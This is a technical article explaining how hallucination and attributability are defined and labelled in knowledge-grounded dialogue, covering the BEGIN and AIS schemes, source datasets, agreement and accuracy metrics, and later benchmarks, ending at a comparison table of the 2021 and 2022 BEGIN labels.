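# Labelling hallucination and attributability in knowledge-grounded dialogue

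## What is labelled: a reply, its source and the conversation

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system converses with a user and is meant to base its statements on a text it receives with the conversation, such as a Wikipedia passage or a company's help pages. These systems often write fluent replies with content that the text does not support, which researchers call hallucination. To measure it, researchers have people label each reply according to whether the text supports it. The labels are used to calculate a system's hallucination rate, and developers also use them as the correct answers when testing programs that detect hallucination automatically.

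The founding studies, from 2021 and 2022, examined systems that ran on GPT-2 and T5, early language models from OpenAI and Google. Those models are long out of date, but evaluators of every newer system face the same decisions, such as how to label a vague reply.

### The task

An evaluator works with three texts. The history, H, is the conversation so far, which some studies cut to the last turn or the last few. The source, K, is the text that should support the reply; papers call it knowledge, evidence or document. The reply, r, is what the system wrote given H and K. A good reply fits H and is supported by K, but a reply can easily meet one demand without the other. A sentence copied straight from the source, for example, may ignore what the user asked. The label for support concerns r and K, but the evaluator still needs H to understand r. For example, an evaluator cannot check "It became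 a single city in 1898" without knowing from the history what "it" refers to.

*Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN (Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded Interaction), a set of machine-written replies with human labels. The source in its opening example is two Wikipedia sentences stating that New York City has five boroughs, each a county of New York State, and that the five merged into one city in 1898. The user has never been to the city and asks to hear more. GPT-2, after training on conversations of this type, answered that New York State was the most populous in the country and had over 46,000 large metropolitan areas. The table compares that answer with a vague one from the same paper and two invented ones, one supported by the source and one contradicting it.

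| Reply | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| "It has five boroughs, which became a single city in 1898." | Supported: the passage contains both statements |
| New York State is the most populous state and has over 46,000 large metropolitan areas | Unsupported: the passage has no population figures and no count of metropolitan areas |
| "The city has six boroughs." | Contradicting: the passage gives five |
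| "I don't know much about NYC." | Generic: the reply conveys nothing about the city to check |

A reply counts as supported, or attributable, only if the source backs everything the reply states. Otherwise it is unsupported, or unattributable. A reply that contradicts the source is therefore also unsupported, and some schemes give it no separate label.

### Support and truth

GPT-2's answer about New York is unsupported and also false, since California has more people, but a reply can have either fault without the other. A reply about the free ferry between Staten Island and Manhattan would be true but unsupported, because the passage does not mention a ferry. If the passage misprinted the year of the merger as 1889, a reply repeating that year would be fully supported but false.

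Evaluators usually judge only whether the source supports a reply. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), an audit of dialogue datasets and the models trained on them, counts a statement as hallucination if the source cannot verify it, "even if it is true in the real world". The same rule covers opinions, feelings and personal experiences. BEGIN applies it to remarks like "I love to take walks in the park", though it notes that such remarks may be acceptable between people.

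The reasoning is clearest in Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under their framework, AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources), an evaluator judges whether a statement holds "according to" the source, not whether it is true. They treat the source as a reference and measure its quality separately, and whoever builds the system can choose trustworthy sources. This makes evaluation easier, because two evaluators can often agree quickly on whether a short passage supports a reply, whereas checking whether the reply is true means searching elsewhere and deciding which results to believe. It also separates errors that need different fixes, because a wrong encyclopedia entry calls for a better source, while an invented statistic calls for a better model.

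The drawback is that the label counts against some good replies. A visitor to New York would probably be glad to hear of the ferry, but the user cannot confirm it from the passage. A system that adds true facts from memory can add false ones the same way, and the user cannot tell them apart from the wording. That seems reason enough to be strict with a system meant to report what a document contains, though the case is weaker for a chat companion.

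### Three collections of human conversations

Models from 2021 and 2022 learned grounded conversation from human-written dialogues. Three English collections of these dialogues recur in the studies. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote all three.

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired workers in unequal roles for *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The "wizard" played an expert and saw Wikipedia passages that a search program fetched at every turn. The "apprentice" played a curious learner and did not see them. Before replying, the wizard clicked the sentence most relevant to the planned reply, or an option for using no sentence. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the text and to present it in a fun and engaging way if they could. The collection has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

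*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) presents CMU-DoG, a collection of 4,112 conversations about 30 films. The source is a document drawn from Wikipedia, with one section of basic facts and reviews and three sections of plot. The sections appeared one after another as the conversation went on. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker had the document and tried to persuade the other to watch the film or to skip it. In the remaining 1,984, both workers had the document and were asked to discuss its content and show whether they liked the film.

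In TopicalChat, pairs of workers with no fixed roles received reading sets made up of Washington Post articles, Wikipedia introductions and "fun facts" from Reddit, then chatted for at least twenty turns (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023, *Topical-Chat*, first presented in 2019). Some pairs had identical reading sets, and others had sets that differed in part. They produced about 11,000 conversations. For every message, the writer recorded where its content came from, and the options included "Personal Knowledge".

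The sources differ in length by a factor of ten. BEGIN reports an average of 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 for CMU-DoG and 271 for TopicalChat. The Wizard of Wikipedia figure covers only the evidence that the wizard selected. The wizard had far more to read. *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2020) reports 60.8 retrieved sentences per turn at 30.7 words each, or nearly 1,900 words. A wizard could therefore take a fact from one sentence, select another as evidence, and end up with a reply that evaluators mark as unsupported. Dziri and colleagues chose Wizard of Wikipedia for the largest round of their audit because short sources save evaluators time.

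None of the three settings kept opinions out. Dinan and colleagues observed that wizards and apprentices shared both facts and personal feelings. Under CMU-DoG's rule, the strictest of the three, workers with the document could not use anything they knew from elsewhere, yet nearly half the conversations called for a judgement of the film. In one published example, a worker with the document for *Inception* says they loved the Dark Knight films. Dziri and colleagues add that crowdworkers had little incentive to stay close to the source, and that some may have ignored it or assumed a fictional persona. Such replies are natural in conversation, but they cause problems when a model learns from them or a researcher uses human replies as the standard for a good reply. Evaluators have therefore labelled human replies as well as machine-written ones.

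### Natural language inference

The first schemes borrowed their labels from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding what the truth of one text, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) uses three labels. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must then be false. Otherwise, the pair is neutral.

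For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to their workers with a photo caption about two dogs running through a field. The caption entails that there are animals outdoors. It contradicts the statement that the pets are sitting on a couch. The statement that some puppies are running to catch a stick is neutral, because the caption does not settle whether it is true.

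To apply this to dialogue, the evaluator treats the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. Entailment then corresponds closely to support. The neutral label fits less well because it covers very different replies. GPT-2's reply about 46,000 metropolitan areas would be neutral towards the New York passage, and so would "I don't know much about NYC". BEGIN therefore divides the neutral class.

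Two sentences may contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. It is often unclear in a conversation whether two sentences describe the same event, whereas a photo caption mostly settles this by fixing the scene. The instructions in both NLI projects also let workers use their knowledge of the world. Anyone who uses NLI to test whether a source supports a reply has to decide how much of that knowledge evaluators may use.

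### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Labels are of little use if another evaluator would have assigned different ones, so studies have several people label the same replies and report how far they agree. The plain percentage flatters them. Suppose two evaluators label 100 replies, each marks 90 as supported, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would already agree on 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the evaluators filled:

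κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to such measures, describes the two that matter most for these labels. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two evaluators. It averages the share of evaluator pairs who agree on each reply, and computes chance agreement from how common each label is overall. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing labels and rating scales, on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. For the hundred replies above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

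By a common rule of thumb, repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and above 0.8 is strong. James warns that not all researchers accept such thresholds. Agreement on one label can also be weaker than the overall figure suggests. In the NLI collection with the dogs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall, 0.77 for contradiction and only 0.60 for neutral.

A second group of measures compares an automatic detector's labels with the human labels. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives an example with 40 items in two classes, which can stand for supported and unsupported replies. The detector marks 20 replies as supported and is right about 15 of them, so its precision for that label is 15/20, or 0.75. People marked 25 replies as supported, so the detector's recall, the share of those 25 that it found, is 15/25, or 0.60.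 F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.67. For the unsupported label, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57.

Macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores for the labels, 0.62 in this case. A rare label counts as much as a common one, so a detector can't score well by always choosing the most common label. If 90 of 100 replies are supported, a detector that marks everything as supported is right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.47 because it scores zero on the unsupported label. Opitz points out that some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two measures can differ by as much as 0.5. BEGIN's figures must be means of per-label F1 scores, because one of its detectors has a precision of 40.8, a recall of 56.5 and an F1 of 25.6, and a harmonic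 mean can't be lower than both of the numbers it is calculated from.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a label, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a reply counts as supported. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice, which *WeCheck* (2022) gives as a reason for using it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported reply scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. If two supported replies score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs of one supported and one unsupported reply are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. The measure requires exactly two kinds of label. *TRUE* (2022), which converted eleven datasets to a two-label format, recommends it over correlations because it is easier to interpret and act on. A developer who wants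 to use the detector must still choose a threshold.

### Who uses the labels

In 2022, Dziri and colleagues pointed to existing conversational products built on language models in customer support, education, e-commerce and health. AI assistants now routinely answer from a supplied text. For example, a user uploads a contract and asks about the notice period, or a chat program searches a collection of documents and replies from the results.

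Developers of dialogue systems use support labels to choose between models and to decide whether to release a new version. People who assemble training data use them to decide which conversations to keep. While a user waits, the system also has to show a reply, attach a warning or hold the reply back. Human evaluators are too slow for this, so an automatic detector has to decide, and developers find out how far to trust it by running it on replies that people have already labelled.

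## Defining support: the "according to" test

In the AIS test of Rashkin and colleagues, an evaluator puts "According to" and the source in front of a statement and decides whether the result is accurate. The test only works on complete sentences, so much of their definition explains how to turn a typical line of dialogue into one.

### From a reply to a sentence

In the paper's main example, a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was. The system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The source, P, is a short Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's dates of birth and death, identifies *Wonderwall Music* as his first solo album, and gives the month of its release.

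The evaluator has to judge a standalone proposition, which Rashkin and colleagues define as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret given only the time of speaking. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because it doesn't identify "he". Adding the name is not enough, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for only one year. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" does qualify. The time of speaking matters for a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now.

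The fuller sentence is called the reply's explicature, a term from linguistics. In AIS, an explicature is a paraphrase that makes sense to someone who has not seen the conversation and is true in exactly the circumstances in which the original reply, read in the conversation, would be true. So it fills in what the reply leaves to the conversation and adds nothing else. If the system had answered only "25 years old", the explicature would still be the fuller sentence. "The band was The Beatles" has no explicature here, because the conversation has not mentioned a band. "It was 25" has none either, because a reader can't be sure that "it" means Harrison.

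The evaluator can now ask whether, according to the Wikipedia paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph does not give his age, but someone born on 25 February 1943 was 25 in November 1968. The statement passes because AIS allows evaluators to draw inferences from the source, including arithmetic.

It is less clear how much outside knowledge evaluators may use. In another example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement puts the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the evaluator also has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. The instructions call for a strict reading without further assumptions, though Rashkin and colleagues accept that people will inevitably use some of their own knowledge.

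In the full definition, s is a sentence from the reply, c is its context (the preceding conversation and the time), and E(c, s) is its explicature. The sentence is attributable if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies P, one or more parts of some body of text, along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in the context c, so E(c, s) exists.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition.
4. A "generic hearer" would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, with "According to P, E(c, s)".

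A correct statement fails the first condition if the system offers no source for it. The fourth condition relies on an idealised hearer, but real evaluators differ. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) had people apply AIS to about 10,000 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. In one example, the system was asked how many countries there are in the United States and answered 50. English-speaking evaluators accepted a passage about a country of 50 states as support, while Telugu speakers who saw the example in Telugu did not. Muller and colleagues suspect that the English speakers read the question loosely because they were familiar with the United States. On a strict reading the Telugu speakers were right, because the passage gives the number of states, not countries.

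### Two questions, with the source hidden at first

Evaluators answer two yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and do not have to learn these definitions. For the first, they see the conversation and the reply, but not the source, and say whether they can understand all the information in the reply. In one example that failed, a user asked about a good age to have children, and the system replied that a good parent may be referred to as a "good parent".

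If the answer is no, the evaluation of that reply ends. If it is yes, the source appears on the screen, and the evaluator says whether it fully supports all the information in the reply.

Evaluators first read the reply without the source because people are used to filling in what an unclear speaker means. The instructions give the example of a user who asks how many NBA championships Michael Jordan won and gets the reply "it is the best team in the NBA". The conversation does not make clear what "it" refers to. An evaluator who could see a passage about the Chicago Bulls could easily decide that "it" means the Bulls and then find the reply supported, but the user would not have had that passage to help them. Rashkin and colleagues found that withholding the source was crucial to making evaluators strict about unclear replies. Even after the source appears, evaluators must not use it to work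 out what the reply means.

The second question requires the source to support every detail. In one example, a user asks when the New York subway opened, and the system replies that it opened in late 1904. The source gives only 1904, so the word "late" makes the whole reply fail. Human answers can fail the same way, as when one described "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel* and the passage named the musical but not the year.

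The whole reply fails partly because supported pieces can add up to an unsupported statement. In another example from the instructions, Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant each won a basketball award four times, according to the source, and four other players won it three times. The reply lists all six as four-time winners. Every name and the number four appear in the source, but the reply combines them wrongly. A single yes-or-no answer also keeps the evaluator's task simple. The drawback is that a reply with nine correct details and one error gets the same label as a complete invention, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need a finer measure.

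Evaluators ignore both the quality of the source and the relevance of the reply. They can also flag an item, which removes it from both scores. Reasons to flag include missing or garbled text, a source that only an expert could understand, and a source too short to settle the matter. For example, the instructions say to flag a reply about where the Hero golf challenge takes place if the source mentions only "the event". However, the line between flagging an item and marking it as not fully supported is not sharp. In the study itself, a reply said that Ann Veneman had received a university award, while the source called the recipient only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five evaluators marked the reply as not fully supported, so it counts against the system, even though its source is unclear about whom it describes, much like the source in the golf example.

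### The Wizard of Wikipedia study

Rashkin and colleagues tested the procedure on 200 replies from each of four systems and 200 from the human "wizards" in Wizard of Wikipedia. The source was the single sentence the wizard had selected. Five people judged each reply, and the majority judgment was used. The judges agreed fairly well. The percentages below exclude flagged replies, and the last column is the product of the previous two.

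| Replies from | Interpretable | Attributable, among interpretable replies | Interpretable and attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia model | 84.4% | 19.8% | 17% |
| T5 | 98.4% | 39.8% | 39% |
| Dodeca, trained on several dialogue tasks | 100.0% | 60.1% | 60% |
| T5 with controls | 99.5% | 92.4% | 92% |
| Human wizards | 100.0% | 15.6% | 16% |

The controlled T5's high score was expected because the model was built to stay close to its source. Its developers steered it with special tags in the input and resampled its output, using rough indicators such as shared wording and the absence of "I".

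The human score was the lowest of all, at 15.6%, or about 30 of the 192 replies that remained after flagging. In one exchange, a user who was born and raised in Kentucky asked whether the wizard had ever been there. The wizard replied that their parents came from Kentucky and that they had visited a few times. The source text covered only what Kentucky is and where it lies. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the score is low because workers were free to add such remarks. The gap between the human score and the controlled T5's 92.4% therefore does not mean that the T5 was better at conversation.

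### Why the two scores belong together

The second study used QReCC, a collection of conversations in which a user asks a series of factual questions. The researchers took 200 examples from conversations of at most five turns, and each example came with a passage that contained the answer. They compared the pretrained T5 model with versions further trained (fine-tuned) on QReCC. To check the measure, they withheld the passage from some of the fine-tuned versions.

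| Replies from | Interpretable | Attributable, among interpretable replies | Interpretable and attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5, small | 43.0% | 82.6% | 36% |
| Pretrained T5, base | 47.0% | 69.1% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned T5 without the passage, small | 57.8% | 25.2% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned T5 without the passage, base | 59.8% | 21.8% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned T5, small | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87% |
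| Fine-tuned T5, base | 98.0% | 87.2% | 85% |
| Human answers | 99.0% | 87.8% | 87% |

On attribution alone, the small pretrained model seems nearly as good as the fine-tuned ones. Its 82.6% is not even significantly below the best score at the 1% level. But the evaluators understood only 86 of its 200 replies, and 71 of those were attributable:

share interpretable × share attributable among interpretable = 0.430 × 0.826 = 0.355

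A user would have got an understandable and supported answer about 36% of the time, compared with 87% for the small fine-tuned model. The replies that pass the first question are also a biased sample. A model that mostly produces fragments but occasionally copies a sentence from the passage can score very well on the second question, because the fragments fail the first and are not scored on the second.

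The same problem arises in current work on citations. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which tests models on material such as video, therefore multiplies an attribution score by coverage, which penalizes models for leaving most facts uncited. On one of its two test sets, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-Omni scored higher on attribution than the "instruct" version (41.2 against 35.4), but lower on the combined score (23.1 against 27.3) because its coverage was lower.

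For the versions of T5 that never saw the passage, between a fifth and a quarter of interpretable replies were still attributable to it, perhaps because the model remembered the fact or repeated something from the conversation. A supported reply therefore doesn't prove that the system used the source. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes the same warning about its automatic support scores. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for passages and a model answers from them.

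A system can also have the right passages and give a correct answer that they do not support. Muller and colleagues found that, among answers that exactly matched the reference answer, 93.1% in Telugu were attributable to at least one of the system's input passages, but only 53.1% in Japanese were.

### Questions, commands and small talk

The system in the Harrison example might follow "he was 25 years old" with "Have you heard that album?" The explicature, "Have you heard the album 'Wonderwall Music'?", is clear enough, but "According to Wikipedia, have you heard the album?" makes no sense, so the question fails the third condition. Commands and requests fail it too. Rashkin and colleagues leave these cases to future work and suggest that evaluators might check only the declarative parts of a reply, or what a question presupposes.

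The two questions evaluators answer do not fully reflect this limit. "Have you heard that album?" is easy to understand, so it passes the first question. The second question asks whether the source supports all the information in the reply. One evaluator might answer yes because the reply contains no information to contradict, and another might answer no because the source contains nothing of the kind. "Sounds fun!" poses the same difficulty, and researchers disagree about how to label such replies.

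Rashkin and colleagues excluded chit-chat, where strict attribution can conflict with other things people want from a conversation. In Wizard of Wikipedia, they did this by sampling only replies to turns that contained a question mark. That was sensible for testing whether people can apply the definition, but the scores describe answers to questions and can't be generalized to whole conversations.

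Suppose half the turns in a conversation contain a question. A system gives supported answers to 90% of those turns and responds to all the others with remarks like "Sounds fun!" In a sample of only the turns with question marks, its support rate would be 90%. Over the whole conversation, the rate would be 45% if vague remarks count as unsupported and 95% if they count as supported. Anyone studying ordinary conversation has to decide how to count such remarks, a decision the sampling rule largely avoided.

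Filtering by question mark is also crude. It excludes requests for information such as "Tell me more about the city", and it keeps questions such as "have you ever been there?", which invite a personal answer that no encyclopedia can support. Such personal questions may partly explain the low human score.

### AIS in 2025 and 2026

Human evaluation by this procedure is slow, so researchers now often replace the evaluator with a model. The best-known automatic version, AutoAIS, treats the test as natural language inference. As *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes it, AutoAIS joins the passages cited for a sentence into a premise, takes the sentence as the hypothesis, and returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The results measure citation recall, which is roughly whether a sentence has all the citations it needs. For citation precision, the model also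 checks each passage separately.

This leaves out the explicature. Xu and colleagues give the example of "It establishes the concept of inertia", which an earlier evaluation program judged without working out what "It" meant. On 1,000 responses from newer models such as GPT-4o, they found that AutoAIS recall had a correlation of only 0.41 with human ratings of single statements and 0.22 with ratings of whole responses, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own metric reached 0.73 and 0.67. However, the raters judged citation quality, including whether citations were redundant or came from a credible source. AIS deliberately ignores credibility, so the low correlations do not show that AutoAIS is equally poor at detecting support.

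Xu and colleagues also found that 13% of statements were based on something other than the retrieved passages. Most of these followed from earlier statements in the response, such as the result of a calculation. Others repeated the user's question or drew on the model's own knowledge. Xu and colleagues exclude all of them from citation scoring. This is reasonable for judging citations but would be too lenient for labelling hallucination, because a support label should flag facts drawn from the model's own knowledge.

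*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) automates the paraphrase. A language model reads the conversation and splits each reply into separate claims, resolving pronouns and other references. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant knew. The model then checks each claim against the source and against claims it has already accepted. It labels each claim it can't verify as an opinion, an abstention, a contradiction or a statement without evidence. AIS has no such categories. Lewis and colleagues tested the method on four collections, one of which consists of 500 replies from the AIS study's two dialogue datasets.

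In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) study the related task of finding the sentences in a text that support a given answer. For some of their tests, a language model rewrote questions from conversations so that each made sense on its own. In their user study, people checked answers faster and more accurately when they saw the supporting sentences.

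Papers differ on whether one unsupported detail should make the whole text unattributable. *SEVA* (2026), which presents an automatic claim checker, keeps this rule. In one of its examples, the claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source has 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The checker marks the number of participants as supported and the number of countries as unsupported, and labels the claim "Not Attributable". *LAQuer* (2025) makes a yes-or-no judgement on each fact and averages the results, so a reply with four supported facts out of five would score 80%. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), from an evaluation campaign for search systems, rates each sentence as having full, partial or no support. The subway reply with "late 1904" would presumably get partial support.

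Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark keeps AIS's strict rule on support, but it tests whether a response addresses the request rather than whether it can be understood. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its idea of full grounding from the AIS paper. Each of its 1,719 prompts combines a request with a document, and language models judge the responses. A single ungrounded claim fails a response, though statements that need no grounding are acceptable. A response that doesn't adequately address the request also counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and the system replies only that the company "faced challenges", an AIS evaluator could understand the reply and find it supported, but it would fail under FACTS. Both judgements are combined into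 one score, so a system can't improve its standing by being evasive. A second version of the benchmark (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) uses the same prompts with newer judge models.

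## Choosing the categories: how BEGIN went from five labels to three

The AIS test gives a yes-or-no answer, so a "no" can cover different kinds of failure. One reply might misstate a number from the source, while another might add a detail that the source never mentions. Dziri and colleagues gave such failures separate labels in the 2021 version of BEGIN but merged them in the 2022 version because they had proved hard to distinguish.

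### Five labels in 2021

The 2021 version of BEGIN contains 8,113 replies. It keeps the entailment and contradiction labels from natural language inference and divides the neutral class into hallucination, off-topic and generic. "Hallucination" is narrower here than in most later work because it excludes replies that contradict the source or change the subject. GPT-2's claim about 46,000 metropolitan areas is a typical hallucination in this sense.

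The table illustrates the five labels with replies based on a single passage about the rapper Kendrick Lamar. According to the passage, he grew up in Compton, California, began his career as a teenager, and got a contract with the label Top Dawg Entertainment because of a mixtape. A user asks what else the system knows about him. The first reply paraphrases one that T5 gave, and the other four are invented. The percentages are for BEGIN's 2021 development set, which is meant for tuning detectors.

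| Label | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source supports the whole reply | He was raised in Compton and started out in music as a teenager. | 33.6% |
| Contradiction | The reply conflicts with the source | He only took up music in his thirties. | 0.6% |
| Hallucination | The reply is relevant, but the source doesn't fully support it | He recorded his first mixtape in his uncle's garage. | 32.2% |
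| Off-topic | The reply gives information from completely outside the source | The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | 6.1% |
| Generic | The reply is too vague to convey information | That's really interesting! | 27.5% |

Raters answered a series of rating questions about each sentence of a reply instead of choosing a label from this list, and Dziri and colleagues derived the label by applying cut-offs to the ratings. Raters therefore didn't have to learn five definitions, but the labels depend on the cut-offs and their order. The test for hallucination came before the one for contradiction, so a sentence that met both cut-offs would have counted as hallucination. The true share of contradictions may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.6%.

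### One question in 2022

For the 2022 version of BEGIN, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues collected labels for 12,288 replies (*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*). They trained four systems on each of three collections: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Two of the systems were plain GPT-2 and T5. The third, DoHA, processes the document and the conversation separately, and the fourth, CTRL-DIALOG, is a controlled T5 like the one in the AIS study. After an automatic filter removed toxic replies, each of the twelve combinations of system and collection contributed about a thousand.

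Three raters saw the source, the previous turn and the reply, and answered one question: "Which of these best describes the highlighted utterance?" The majority answer became the label. If all three raters gave different answers, the reply was excluded.

| Label | Wording put to raters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | "All information is fully supported by the document" | 23.5% |
| Not attributable | "Contains any unsupported Information" | 70.1% |
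| Generic | "too bland or not specific enough to be sharing any new information" | 6.4% |

Under the instructions, unsupported information may be false or unverifiable, and it includes personal stories and opinions. Contradictions and off-topic statements belong in the same class. As in AIS, one wrong detail is enough to put a reply in that class.

Dziri and colleagues left out the first AIS question, whether the reply is understandable, because more than 90% of the conversational replies in the AIS study had passed it. This saves a step, but garbled replies have no label of their own, and raters presumably called them unsupported or generic.

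### Why the boundaries were hard to draw

Before the main round, Dziri and colleagues ran a pilot in which they tried to separate hallucination, contradiction and off-topic, but they found the boundaries hard to define and annotate. A published reply from DoHA illustrates the difficulty. According to the source, Ringo Starr and George Carlin each narrated at least 52 episodes of *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and *Pokémon* has over 750 episodes. DoHA generated the claims that Ringo Starr created *Pokémon*, that George Carlin directed it, and that there were 100 episodes in total.

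The episode count contradicts the source. The claim about Starr is harder to classify. The passage doesn't rule out that he also created *Pokémon*, so strictly the claim is an unsupported addition. But most raters know that it is false, and it looks like a garbled version of what the passage says about the other series, so many would be tempted to call it a contradiction. Whatever they decide about each claim, a scheme with one label per reply still forces them to choose between the two.

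Whether a response contradicts the passage or adds to it sometimes depends on facts that neither text contains. Suppose a system reading the Lamar passage replies that he signed with Aftermath, another record label. The reply contradicts the passage if a musician can have only one label, but adds to it if he signed a second deal later, as Lamar did. The same difficulty arises in NLI when it is unclear whether two sentences describe the same event.

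Hallucination and off-topic are just as hard to tell apart. "Dr. Dre grew up in Compton too" mentions a place from the passage, but it is about a different person in the same profession. Raters could disagree about whether the reply is relevant but unsupported, or off-topic. They don't have to decide under the 2022 question, because the passage doesn't mention Dr. Dre and the reply is unsupported either way.

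### What the merger gains and loses

Merging the categories removes distinctions that raters can't make consistently and that don't affect whether the source supports the reply, but the labels then give less information about what went wrong.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, argue for keeping that information. Their framework, AttrScore, labels an answer attributable if the source fully supports it, extrapolatory if the source lacks the information needed to check it, and contradictory if the two conflict. In one contradictory example, the search engine New Bing put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% and cited a page that gave 3.81%. In an extrapolatory example, it gave $6.34 as the highest petrol price in California and cited an article with only the national average.

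Yue and colleagues argue that knowing the type of error helps users judge the risk and developers design a remedy. The two Bing answers need different fixes. A better search might find a page that confirms the Californian price; if not, the system can delete the sentence. For German unemployment, the search had already found the right page, but the model misread it. A developer who sees only the label "not attributable" on both answers can't tell whether to work on the search or the model.

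Keeping contradiction as a separate label would have made little difference in BEGIN's own data. Contradictions made up 0.6% of the 2021 development set. If that share held for all 8,113 replies, there were about 49 contradictions, too few to say much about how systems contradict their sources. The three merged labels together covered 38.9% of replies, and only 1.5% of those were contradictions.

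However, the low share of contradictions means that a detector tested on replies distributed like these could miss every contradiction and still find 98.5% of the merged class. Some detectors do find far fewer contradictions than other unsupported statements. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tests a method for finding unsupported passages on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked unsupported words. RAGTruth separates "baseless" information from conflicts with the source, and divides each type into evident and subtle cases. The method's recall was 75.8% for evident baseless information and 82.9% for subtle, but only 15.8% for evident conflicts and 18.3% for subtle ones. The researchers suspect that baseless statements stand out because their content doesn't appear in the source, whereas a conflict usually repeats most of the source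 and changes a detail.

Yue and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2023 version of GPT-4. On 242 answers from New Bing, its F1 without examples in the prompt was 87.3 for attributable answers, 89.6 for extrapolatory ones and 45.0 for contradictory ones. The models they tested mostly mistook contradictory answers for attributable ones. For instance, GPT-4 accepted a salary of $131,930 although the source gave $132,147. This is worse than confusing one type of error with another, because the user then sees a wrong figure with a citation attached.

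Contradictions are not rare in every dataset. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from one model, factual contradictions account for 58.9% of the marked errors. That category covers wrong factual values, so it differs slightly from BEGIN's, which covers conflict with a supplied text. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a breakdown of PHANTOM, a set of questions about company filings, in which only 0.8% of the hallucinations are contradictions and 81.3% are "misrepresentations" of the source. A misquoted revenue figure could plausibly go under either name, so a low share of contradictions can come from the definitions as much as from the systems.

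Some researchers go further and label a claim as hallucination only if it is contradictory or false. A judging prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts a claim as hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer, contradicts itself or gets a specific detail wrong, but not if it adds correct details that the reference lacks. This suits open-domain questions, where the reference is a short answer and a good reply may well contain more. Under BEGIN, the same details would make a reply not attributable.

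### Comparing the two versions

Since the 2022 labels merge three of the 2021 labels, it is tempting to convert the older figures and read off a trend.

| | 2021, converted | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33.6% | 23.5% |
| Unsupported | 38.9% | 70.1% |
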